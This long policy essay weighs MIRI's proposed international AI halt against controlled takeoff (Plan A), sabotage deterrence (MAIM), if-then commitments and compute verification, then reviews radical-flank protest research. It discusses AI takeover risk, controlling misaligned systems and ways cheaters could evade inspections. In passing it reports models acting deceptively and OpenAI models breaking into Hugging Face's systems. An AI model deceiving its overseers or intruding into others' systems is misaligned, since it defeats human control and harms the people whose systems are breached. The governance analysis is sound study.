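Alexander imagines billions of expert-level AI systems doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. In a related discussion of MIRI's views, another researcher, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent, made the more modest argument that building human-level systems would let developers study them and learn when serious misalignment appears. The researcher thought developers could probably control these systems even if they were misaligned.

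Opponents doubt that a system could be good enough to do the hard parts of the research and still be safe to rely on. Soares thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. One commenter argued that the skills AI systems have, or will soon have, are not the ones whose shortage holds alignment research back. The commenter also doubted that dozens of companies would apply the best available safeguards every time, for years.

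The worry about wrong answers is serious because a flawed alignment method might pass every test people could run on expert-level systems, then fail on a superintelligence. Supporters have a partial answer. Alexander would use the AI systems to find out how far to trust them before relying on their larger ideas. Larsen, if the comments are his, thought controlled systems could plausibly do vital work but wasn't confident that they could. If they couldn't, he would fall back on enhancing human intelligence, which some defenders of a halt also hope to do before anyone builds superintelligence.

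Raymond Arnold, who works at Lightcone Infrastructure and helped with Plan A, compared a shutdown with a controlled takeoff in a 2025 post. He thought AI might be able to help align AI, but not under commercial pressure. When a competitor is about to release a product and the evidence of danger is unclear, a company has a strong incentive to decide that its safeguards are good enough. Arnold conceded that MIRI's side has biases too. He thought either plan could remove the commercial pressure if a trusted outside body controlled the chips and decided whether the next training run could go ahead. Amodei's voluntary pacing would leave much of that pressure in place.

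### Would a long agreement collapse?

Plan A rejects a shutdown mainly because it predicts that one would eventually break down. Alexander cites arms treaties as examples. The START agreements between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and the last agreement expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also expects that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its chips could build a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade, and that cheaper training would gradually make cheating easier.

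Lifland puts the chance that an agreement dissolves or becomes badly impaired at roughly 35 to 40 percent within five years, with wide uncertainty. If the risk stayed constant at the middle of that range, the chance of an agreement still working properly would be

0.625² ≈ 39 percent after ten years, and

0.625⁶ ≈ 6 percent after thirty.

By these figures, a thirty-year halt is unlikely to last, but even Plan A's ten-year deal is more likely to fail than to last. Lifland guesses that a shutdown would be more fragile than Plan A's deal because better AI could help develop technologies that stabilize an agreement. He admits that AI progress might instead destabilize it.

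He argues that if a deal ended after three years, Plan A would at least have produced a lot of useful safety research, and a shutdown much less. But he thinks a shutdown is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that under Plan A officials would be more likely to misjudge a system and allow progress too quickly. If he thought the deal was very unlikely to collapse, he would rate the two plans about equally and might prefer the shutdown.

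An opponent of Plan A agreed that collapse was a big problem but denied that getting closer to dangerous capabilities would help. A ban on training new models is an obvious stopping point, and once states have moved past it, they may struggle to agree on another.

What happens after a halt ends matters as much as how long it lasts. One reader of Arnold's post feared that a halt might end after an election or a change in the balance of power, and that the world would then rush through the remaining steps. A defender of MIRI's agreement replied that anyone able to choose when to restart could also choose to restart slowly. That is true if the ending is planned, but it doesn't help if a government withdraws from the agreement.

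A reader suggested that states could lower the stakes by dismantling chip factories and the machines that equip them. A reply that seems to have come from the Plan A team called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better. The main concern it raised was that a secret project with, say, 100,000 chips would give a country a bigger advantage if nobody else had many. A member of Lightcone's staff who had spent months on Plan A also preferred options closer to what MIRI wants, either a halt of more than 25 years or a version of the plan that restricts chips and lets algorithms improve.

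### An older warning that a pause would backfire

Fear of a sudden race after a pause predates both plans. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She expected that alignment researchers would have only weaker models to test their ideas on. She also argued that hardware would keep improving, so AI capabilities could jump when the pause ended, and that capabilities research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

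Unlike Plan A, Belrose was optimistic about alignment. She pointed out that developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. MIRI answers that seeing a network's numbers is different from understanding them.

Her warning about other countries applies mainly to national or voluntary pauses, which most people were discussing in 2023. MIRI's later proposed agreement would cover all the major developers, track chips and restrict research, so it would address much of her remaining criticism as long as the parties kept to it. Karnofsky shared her worry in 2023 about progress building up during a pause, but he still favored some incomplete pauses. Her point about testing ideas on weak models has held up best, and it became part of the case for Plan A.

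### Forethought's objection to Plan A

By 2026 researchers were using the argument about stored-up progress against controlled takeoff itself. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, pointed out that Plan A holds back software while letting companies build enormous numbers of chips. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, it compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

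In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times faster. The speedup after a growth factor of *C* is therefore

5^(log₁₀ *C*),

which gives 5² = 25 in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 in 2040. An explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and well under a day in 2040. A government could start one in secret and finish before anyone stopped it, and fear of this might tempt its rival to go first.

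Plan A acknowledges the problem and proposes to solve it with a threat of mutual destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. A country that caught the other cheating would destroy the cheater's data centers. For this to work, that country would have to notice the cheating within days or even hours, and strike before the cheater could defend its machines or copy its best models elsewhere.

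Forethought mainly doubts that a government would enforce the deal by destroying its rival's data centers. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter the wronged country from responding to a violation. If China destroyed American data centers, it would expect to lose its own, and probably much of an economy that by then depended on AI and robots. It would also fall further behind, because the computing power left in storage would favor the United States by about ten to one, up from less than two to one before the attack. China might decide to join the race instead. It would choose destruction only if its leaders still believed that a fast race could end in an AI takeover, and later leaders might not.

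One possible remedy Forethought suggests is to let very reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. It leans toward freezing chip production first and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software, because governments could add chips later if that went badly but would be reluctant to destroy chips they already had. However, software leaks more easily to secret projects, and adding computing power is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, partly because it can leave a model's reasoning easier to read. Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A despite its objections. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought who had criticized MIRI's book, wrote that having the option to slow AI down in future would be "extremely valuable".

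Forethought does not discuss MIRI's agreement, and its objection applies there only in part. Under MIRI's cap, a cheater would first need to train much better models, probably over months, so inspectors would have longer to notice. It would not already have widespread expert-level systems or published but forbidden algorithms to use. The economy would also depend less on the machines that enforcement might destroy. The cap's advantage shrinks if countries keep making chips to run permitted models. By the same formula, ten times as many chips would make an eventual explosion five times faster.

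The doubt about willpower also applies to MIRI's agreement. If the United States or China broke it, the other would have to decide whether to confront a nuclear power or start racing. Scher and colleagues would have each member gather its own chips in data centers, and if these were on home soil, disrupting them by force could mean war. Plan A would place them abroad, an odd arrangement meant to avoid that risk. MIRI's agreement would therefore give states more time to respond to cheating, but possibly worse options.

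### Is there a way out of the halt, and who could do research during it?

A commenter called Thomas, who may be Larsen, said that MIRI's agreement lacked a good exit plan because it would slow practical safety research instead of speeding it up. A defender of the agreement replied that its governing body could change the rules once developers produced credible safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and saw no point in specifying more now because people will know more later. Thomas answered that if the body started approving AI development, the world would basically be following Plan A. The defender more or less agreed and wondered why Plan A's supporters saw such a large difference between the two.

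Much of the difference is in what would count as a good enough safety case. Larsen would accept one based on control, which could allow progress to resume before anyone had solved alignment. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt are much harder to meet, and no one has shown how researchers could meet them quickly while obeying the limits in MIRI's agreement.

The critic who had asked about the need for decades also objected to the limits on research, writing that alignment research benefits from capable models to experiment on, AI assistants, computing power, money and talented people, as well as time. A defender suggested that safety researchers could ask the international body for more computing power, and that independent experts could check whether they needed it. MIRI would make such projects an exception, while Plan A would build its whole schedule around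 them. A slow or timid committee could do a lot of damage to alignment research under MIRI's approach, though a lenient one could approve dangerous work in the name of safety under Plan A.

Someone replying for the MIRI team admitted that the team did not yet have good answers about exactly which research to restrict. The November version does list explicitly permitted methods, which should protect some harmless work.

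One reader objected to Plan A's openness, fearing that researchers would eventually publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centers would not catch. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power, but gave no evidence for the figure in that exchange. If the first reader is right, MIRI's research limits are necessary despite their drawbacks.

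### Which plan is easier to win?

Supporters of controlled takeoff often say that governments will never agree to a shutdown. Arnold, who generally favors a shutdown, argued that persuading governments to gather and monitor their chips would already be an enormous political achievement. Leaders willing to do that must have become far more worried about AI, and might accept a halt as well. He thought "everyone just stop" was an easier rule to agree on than a promise to proceed carefully. Regulators under a controlled takeoff would have to judge year after year which training runs were safe, while companies tried to influence them.

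One reader of his post agreed that a shutdown was simpler but thought a controlled takeoff much more likely. The reader wrote that many experts don't consider alignment extremely hard, and that whichever country wins the race might control the future. The reader added that leaders tend to be old, and some might gamble on superintelligence saving them from dying of natural causes. Another reader answered that most people would be horrified by even a 5 percent chance of destroying the world. The first reader was guessing about leaders and the second about the public, which might reject a gamble that its leaders would take in private.

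A commenter called Thomas thought a shutdown was probably somewhat harder to win than Plan A, but said even this was not obvious. People who dislike technology in general might prefer a shutdown to Plan A, which would automate much of the economy before 2040. Another commenter, on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, saw political momentum moving toward a shutdown and asked why campaigners shouldn't use that momentum.

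Greenblatt thinks the core of Plan A, verification and strong transparency, would be useful even if governments carried it out partially or badly. MIRI could make a similar argument for its agreement, which also has chip monitoring as an early stage. Arnold worried that a partly implemented controlled takeoff might be mistaken for a complete one while companies kept racing.

Researchers' beliefs about whether a shutdown is feasible also affect how they answer MIRI in public. A PauseAI volunteer described asking a former MIRI researcher to sign PauseAI US's petition. The researcher was very worried about extinction but declined, saying that a shutdown wasn't feasible. The volunteer urged people in that position to say openly that they would prefer a shutdown if they thought governments could achieve one. In the same discussion, a supporter of controlled takeoff agreed and stated that preference.

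## What have policy think tanks said about an international halt?

None of the main policy think tanks is known to have endorsed or rejected the agreement MIRI proposed in November 2025. This is true of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Foundation for American Innovation. Their silence could mean anything from opposition to lack of interest. Several of them have worked on problems that any such agreement would have to solve.

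The closest thing to a direct reply is *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which appeared two months before the agreement and answered several critics, including David Abecassis of MIRI. Dan Hendrycks directs CAIS and Adam Khoja does research there, but they were defending their own plan for superintelligence rather than reviewing MIRI's. MIRI's Aaron Scher and two people from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy were among the 27 co-authors of a July 2025 Oxford report on checking whether countries keep AI agreements. According to its title page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in the report.

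### If-then commitments

The Carnegie Endowment published a detailed version of the conditional pause in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In it, Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at Carnegie and now at Anthropic, explained how a company or regulator could write such a commitment precisely enough to test. An if-then commitment names a "tripwire" capability and the safeguards a developer must have once a model reaches it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to wait.

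In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if it gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. Its developer needs to make sure that even determined users can't get the advice, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even store it. The developer would probably have to pause development earlier, once tests showed that a model was close to the tripwire.

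The ideal test would give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine and textbooks, then see who could build the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky suggested having volunteers work with a harmless substitute, or putting a human expert in the model's place to learn which steps need the most help. Most tests in 2024 only checked whether a model could answer questions about chemistry or biology. A poor score suggests that a model is far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't show that it could guide an attack.

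Even a realistic trial could miss a dangerous model. If each volunteer had exactly a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that none of 20 volunteers succeeded would be

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent,

and with 30 volunteers it would still be about 4 percent. Karnofsky accepted that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, and said developers could leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close. Scher drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty in his 2025 talk. He compared continuing AI development to driving toward a cliff edge in fog, where the sensible thing is to brake now.

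Karnofsky didn't think voluntary commitments would be enough. He expected companies to keep racing toward large commercial opportunities, and wrote that the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. In the meantime, companies could include an escape clause in their commitments that released them if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued for putting out early versions and improving them. Karnofsky thought regulators might have something mature enough to turn into law by about late 2026. The weakness he had foreseen in voluntary commitments appeared before then, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

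Some people who want a halt now argue that developers have already crossed reasonable tripwires. The online post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 under which developers would pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their makers' goals. It says that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on its list. The post fairly warns that people easily get used to danger signs, but choosing tripwires is also easier after seeing what models can do.

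*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for turning if-then commitments into a treaty between the most powerful countries. One reader asked whether this meant racing "to the brink" and hoping to stop in time, and exactly how countries would verify each other's compliance. The second question also applies to MIRI's agreement.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has promoted a more confrontational alternative. Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals and perhaps disable their nuclear weapons, so those rivals would threaten to sabotage its project before it was finished. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. CAIS's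 advocacy arm has urged policymakers to put the strategy into action, so it is more than Hendrycks's personal opinion.

Under MAIM, governments would first spy on one another's AI projects and discuss what they would not tolerate. Their clearest red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. If a rival crossed the line, a government could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers or attack other targets. Starting small would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is credible because large data centers are hard to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and countries could block the supply of chips for months or years.

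Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without "a robust mechanism to detect and deny violations". They also doubt that governments would hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason. They think fear of sabotage gives governments that reason, so deterrence can lead to an enforceable agreement.

This objection is stronger against a halt based on promises than against MIRI's agreement, which already provides for inspections, sanctions and disruption. Yudkowsky had gone further in his 2023 TIME article, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MAIM and MIRI's halt therefore both depend on a credible threat of force. They differ mainly in how early countries set the limit and whether they agree on it first.

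In the MIRI essay *Refining MAIM*, which gives his own views rather than the institute's, Abecassis argues that Hendrycks's red line comes far too late. Once AI systems can do research alone, progress might be too fast for a rival to notice and respond. A country could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect AI systems doing research alone to take months to years to produce superintelligence. They add that a somewhat vague red line can still work, and cite American hints that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response.

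Abecassis's most original objection is that under MAIM, a country threatens sabotage to make its rival accept inspectors, but without inspectors it may not know when the rival has crossed the line. The country could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would make escalation more likely.

He also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage by the United States and China slowed AI development but never stopped it, though he admits the sample is small.

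Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues made a simpler point, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, and so does a country that ignores the threat and gets sabotaged. Suppose sabotage stops a project with probability *p*. The country expects to gain *V* if the project succeeds, and being attacked costs it *L* on top of losing the project. If the country cares only about the average outcome, the threat deters it when

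*L* > *V* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, *L* must be more than one-ninth of *V*. When the prize is world dominance, that is an enormous penalty. If the attack destroys only the AI project, *L* is close to zero and the country has little reason to stop. Abecassis acknowledges that a cautious government might still prefer to stop. Otherwise, the threat has to cover more than the AI project, which makes war more likely.

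Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined country. They argue that the country would have to spend money protecting its data centers instead of improving its models, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and a co-author, compares the plan with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong standard, because preventing an attack on one's position doesn't require the ability to retaliate afterwards.

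Abecassis would set the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, both of which outsiders can monitor more easily than research. He admits this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also make deterrence much more like MIRI's proposed agreement.

Despite this dispute, MIRI lists the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first among the organizations it recommends to readers. CAIS has also been friendly toward calls for a prohibition. It wrote in its newsletter that the October 2025 statement had produced "a powerful consensus opinion" about AI's risks, but did not say that CAIS itself wanted a moratorium.

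### Definition, power and China

Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors might prove that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations without showing that it is safe. This is a problem for any rule that depends on counting operations. MIRI's low cap leaves a margin for this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

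A low training limit also doesn't restrict existing models. In August 2025, Scher said that governments could ban large training runs and let people keep using current models because, as far as he knew, nobody had trained a dangerous one. If somebody had, he said, governments would need a different cutoff. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A government adopting MIRI's agreement after that might reasonably want to restrict some existing models too.

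Dean Ball complained on social media, in a personal capacity, that a real ban would need an immensely powerful global body. Baker and colleagues raise a related concern that verification itself could centralize information and power if governments used it without restraint. For example, a device that reports what a chip is doing might also be able to switch the chip off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power.

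Scher and colleagues propose leaving most verification to the leading states, which should make it harder for either the United States or China to misuse these powers against the other. This arrangement would protect smaller countries much less, and they would face pressure to join a coalition led by those two countries.

Competition with China makes an international halt harder to achieve. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that lobbyists dissuaded the US Congress from regulating AI by arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead. They add that China's government has retreated from stricter proposals of its own amid fears of falling behind. A halt that bound only one of the two countries would let the other get ahead.

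MIRI therefore wants both countries as founding members. Scher adds that superintelligence would be a poor weapon because a misaligned one would also kill its builders. That argument should persuade leaders who expect to lose control of it, but leaders who trust their own engineers will still want it. Scher cites Cold War arms control as evidence that rivals can restrain themselves, though he doesn't claim it would be easy. He also mentions the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of about $4 trillion when he spoke. The figures measure different things, but they give some idea of how much stronger commercial opposition to a halt would be.

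### Could anyone check that a halt was working?

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing hardware as a promising place to check on AI because developers can't do without it and large amounts are hard to hide. The computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. That is 20 doublings, or

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

times as much. But counting chips isn't enough if countries may go on using them, because a data center full of legal activity could also be training a forbidden model. Inspectors need to know what the chips are computing, and no government will simply hand over its secrets.

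*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. Both sides inspect a data center's hardware and then monitor it for tampering. As the chips work, the system produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that can later be used to verify the data but don't reveal it. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data center that the two sides build and guard together. Computers there check that the data matches the commitments and whether the work followed the rules. The other side learns the result without seeing the data.

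Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Some leading chips already have security features that would help. Adding new features would take years, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a chip contained no hidden functions. Separate devices attached to the network might take only months to build and install, though the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale are unclear.

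Baker and colleagues recommend combining six methods, so that a cheater who defeats one might still fail against another.

| Method | How it could reveal cheating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep records of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
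| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected projects | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

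If each of the six methods independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss about 1.6 percent (0.5⁶). The last three, which countries could use soonest because they need no new technology, would together miss 12.5 percent. The true figure would probably be higher, since a government with very loyal staff could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programs.

MIRI's halt would be harder to verify than most of the rules these researchers consider. Baker and colleagues look at projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and deliberately exclude smaller activities. A training run at MIRI's limit needs only about 230 H100s for a hundred days, so a developer could break the agreement with a project too small for their study to cover. Harack and colleagues come closer to what MIRI needs because they assume that developers will learn to spread training across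 many small data centers. Scher accepts that small data centers are difficult to find, and he calls the ban on AI research another weak point because verifying it "looks pretty hard".

### Why study verification without supporting a halt?

Institutes can study verification without wanting a halt because the same tools could enforce much milder rules. Baker and colleagues mention safety tests before a model's release, limits on military AI and agreements to share AI's benefits, but leave the choice of rules to others. They also suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might replace some export bans with more precise controls, which could let American companies sell more chips. MIRI's summary of its own verification research includes ways to certify the results of safety tests, which a conditional pause would also require.

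Researchers who disagree about policy can still study together whether inspections are possible. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for instance, compares ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centers, and sorts them partly by how much access the suspected country must grant. That comparison is as useful for a licensing agreement as for a halt. An institute that advises governments may also fear losing influence if it recommends something officials consider impossible, though none of the seven is known to have given that reason.

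If governments agreed to a halt before the monitoring devices were ready, they would have to rely mostly on physical inspections, informants and spies. They might then have to switch off many chips that MIRI's agreement would allow people to keep using, because inspectors couldn't be sure that those chips weren't training a new model.

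## Does demanding a halt make moderate regulation easier to pass?

Nobody has shown that MIRI's demand makes moderate AI regulation easier to pass. Research on other movements gives the idea some support, but mainly for groups that use radical tactics, such as damaging property. MIRI instead writes books and briefs politicians. American voters already favored moderate rules by wide margins months before any prominent US politician proposed banning superintelligence.

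The argument has four steps:

1. Politicians avoid discussing a halt because they fear ridicule.
2. Organizations that openly demand a halt make it easier to discuss.
3. Lesser measures, such as compulsory safety tests, then look moderate.
4. Legislators pass the lesser measures.

One PauseAI volunteer called this a "pincer movement", in which radicals prepare an audience for moderates to persuade. The idea made the volunteer less worried about doing harm if the demand for a pause turned out to be mistaken, though it wasn't their reason for campaigning.

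MIRI wants to shatter the Overton window, not to make compromises easier. A modest testing law could even set MIRI back if it made politicians feel they had dealt with the problem. Still, MIRI accepts part of the reasoning, writing in 2024 that having its measures "in play" helps a lot even if they aren't universally popular. It also expected that some people would discount it or stop inviting it to meetings for a while, and it left coalition-building to other organizations.

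### Which way does a listener move?

In the debate on Arnold's post about shutdowns and controlled takeoff, another PauseAI volunteer argued that it is safer to ask for too much than too little. The volunteer reasoned that a politician who wants AI companies to proceed with caution will move toward more caution on hearing "shut it down", while one who would have supported a shutdown will move toward less on hearing "proceed with caution". The volunteer added that if a campaign for a shutdown fails, the world falls back on one of the other plans anyway.

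Both of the volunteer's politicians already think AI is dangerous. Another politician might hear "shut it down", decide that everyone worried about AI is unreasonable, and vote against safety tests as well. That would make the other plans harder to carry out than if nobody had campaigned for a shutdown.

Some influential people have reacted roughly like that. When FLI published its 2025 statement against superintelligence, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, although it applied only to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks FLI's 2023 pause letter did similar damage. He welcomed it at the time but later said he had been wrong to, because opponents had spent years using the letter as a "club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. This is one writer's impression, but he followed the debate closely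 and shares most of the campaigners' fears.

Opponents may also object more to a demand that campaigners consider milder. Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet if FLI's statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He objected to the words about waiting until superintelligence was safe, because he couldn't see how research would continue under that rule. Kokotajlo replied that the drafters had probably meant those words as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent.

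A campaign for a halt could please most voters and still make moderate regulation harder to pass if it turned one party against AI safety. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill, so opposition from one party can be enough to stop it.

### Experiments on radical flanks

Sociologists call a movement's more radical groups its radical flank. The flank might help moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them through guilt by association. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total.

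In the climate experiment, participants read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Separately, the researchers varied whether the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group and said how much they supported it.

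Average support for the moderate group was 69.3 points among people who had read about peaceful methods and 73.2 among those who had read about violent ones. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers varied, was about 27.8 points, so the effect was

(73.15 − 69.31) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations.

The animal rights experiment gives the same figure, which is a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about violence would support the moderates more strongly about 54 percent of the time.

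In the climate experiment, the radical aim did not increase support for the moderate group. That support differed by only about half a point between people who had read about the one-year deadline and those who had read about the 15-year one. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more about a group from its actions than from its stated aims.

Later studies disagree about whether even radical tactics reliably help moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed fake newspaper articles about protests to 485 people in the UK and 455 in the US. Radical protesters increased support for the moderates in the UK study, but only reduced support for themselves in the US study. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit for moderates and a drop in support for climate policies such as a carbon tax after extreme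 protests.

### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

In these experiments, people read about both groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes a favorable comparison more likely. Studies of real protests avoid this problem.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) polled people in the UK just before and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking traffic and disrupting sports events. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, according to a literature review by the Climate Emergency Fund (2026). The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has a reason to emphasize this result. Comparing polls from before and after the protests also can't rule out other causes for the rise. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) judge in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*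 that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

Berglund and colleagues' own findings fit the claim that radicals can get a subject discussed. Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against climate policy, and it helped force politicians to take a position on new oil and gas licences. But it got attention through disruption. In April 2023, a London march by Extinction Rebellion drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet newspapers paid more attention to Just Stop Oil's small actions that month. That is discouraging for MIRI, which hopes to bring 100,000 people to a lawful march in Washington.

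In Germany, the effect on reader comments depended on the news outlet's politics. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. They studied how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes toward the more moderate Fridays for Future. When outlets had published more about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, articles became more favorable to Fridays for Future. Comments also became more favorable at left-leaning outlets, but less favorable at right-leaning ones. The benefit disappeared over longer periods.

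Most right-leaning people who commented on news articles already disliked Fridays for Future, and additional news about a more radical climate group made right-leaning commenters like it less. The asymmetry argument leaves out politicians who react this way, though people who comment on news articles are not typical voters.

### Why the research transfers poorly to MIRI

MIRI pursues a radical aim by conventional methods, and in experiments by Simpson and colleagues, a group's radical aim did not significantly increase support for moderates. If their result applies to AI at all, the radical flank is StopAI, whose members have broken the law, and MIRI is one of the moderate groups that might benefit.

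But the experiments don't rule out a small benefit from radical aims. The group most like MIRI had an extreme aim and peaceful methods. In both experiments, support for the moderates was slightly higher alongside this group than alongside a peaceful group with a moderate aim (70.2 against 68.4 points in the climate experiment). Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The test of aims was also weaker than the test of tactics, because participants rated the extreme climate aim about 26 points more radical than the moderate one, and the violent methods about 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones.

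A larger gap in the evidence is that these studies mostly measured support for moderate groups, while the argument about AI concerns moderate laws. A voter can like Friends of the Earth a little more without changing which laws they want. Simpson and colleagues also asked about climate policies and found no evidence that radical tactics had increased or reduced support for them.

Extreme aims also reduced support for the groups that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals instead of improving conditions on farms. That drop was about eight times as large as the gain that radical tactics brought the moderates. MIRI seems willing to accept this kind of loss.

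The language used to call for a halt might also reduce support for it. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, and reports three experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for a cause. Some readers would probably consider Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes on data centers inflammatory. But the experiments covered animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, which are very different from a magazine article about enforcing a treaty.

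### Experiments on AI messages

Several researchers have tested warnings about AI, but none is known to have tested whether demanding a halt changes support for milder rules.

Warnings of extinction have had mixed results. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction motivated them least. It scored 14 on the researchers' index of willingness to act, while environmental harm scored 100, according to the online essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing messages on 1,063 people. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work in advocacy, so they have practical experience but may also favor a particular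 strategy.

Other results are better for campaigners. In experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and UK, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. In another experiment, 1,200 Americans read fearful, hopeful or mixed appeals about AI and extinction. All the appeals increased support for regulation, and the hopeful ones increased it most. The fearful ones had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

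So talking about extinction can increase support for regulation, even if it rarely gets people to act. That supports MIRI's case for speaking bluntly about the danger, but it doesn't show that demanding a halt increases that support further, since an organization could give the same warning and ask only for safety tests.

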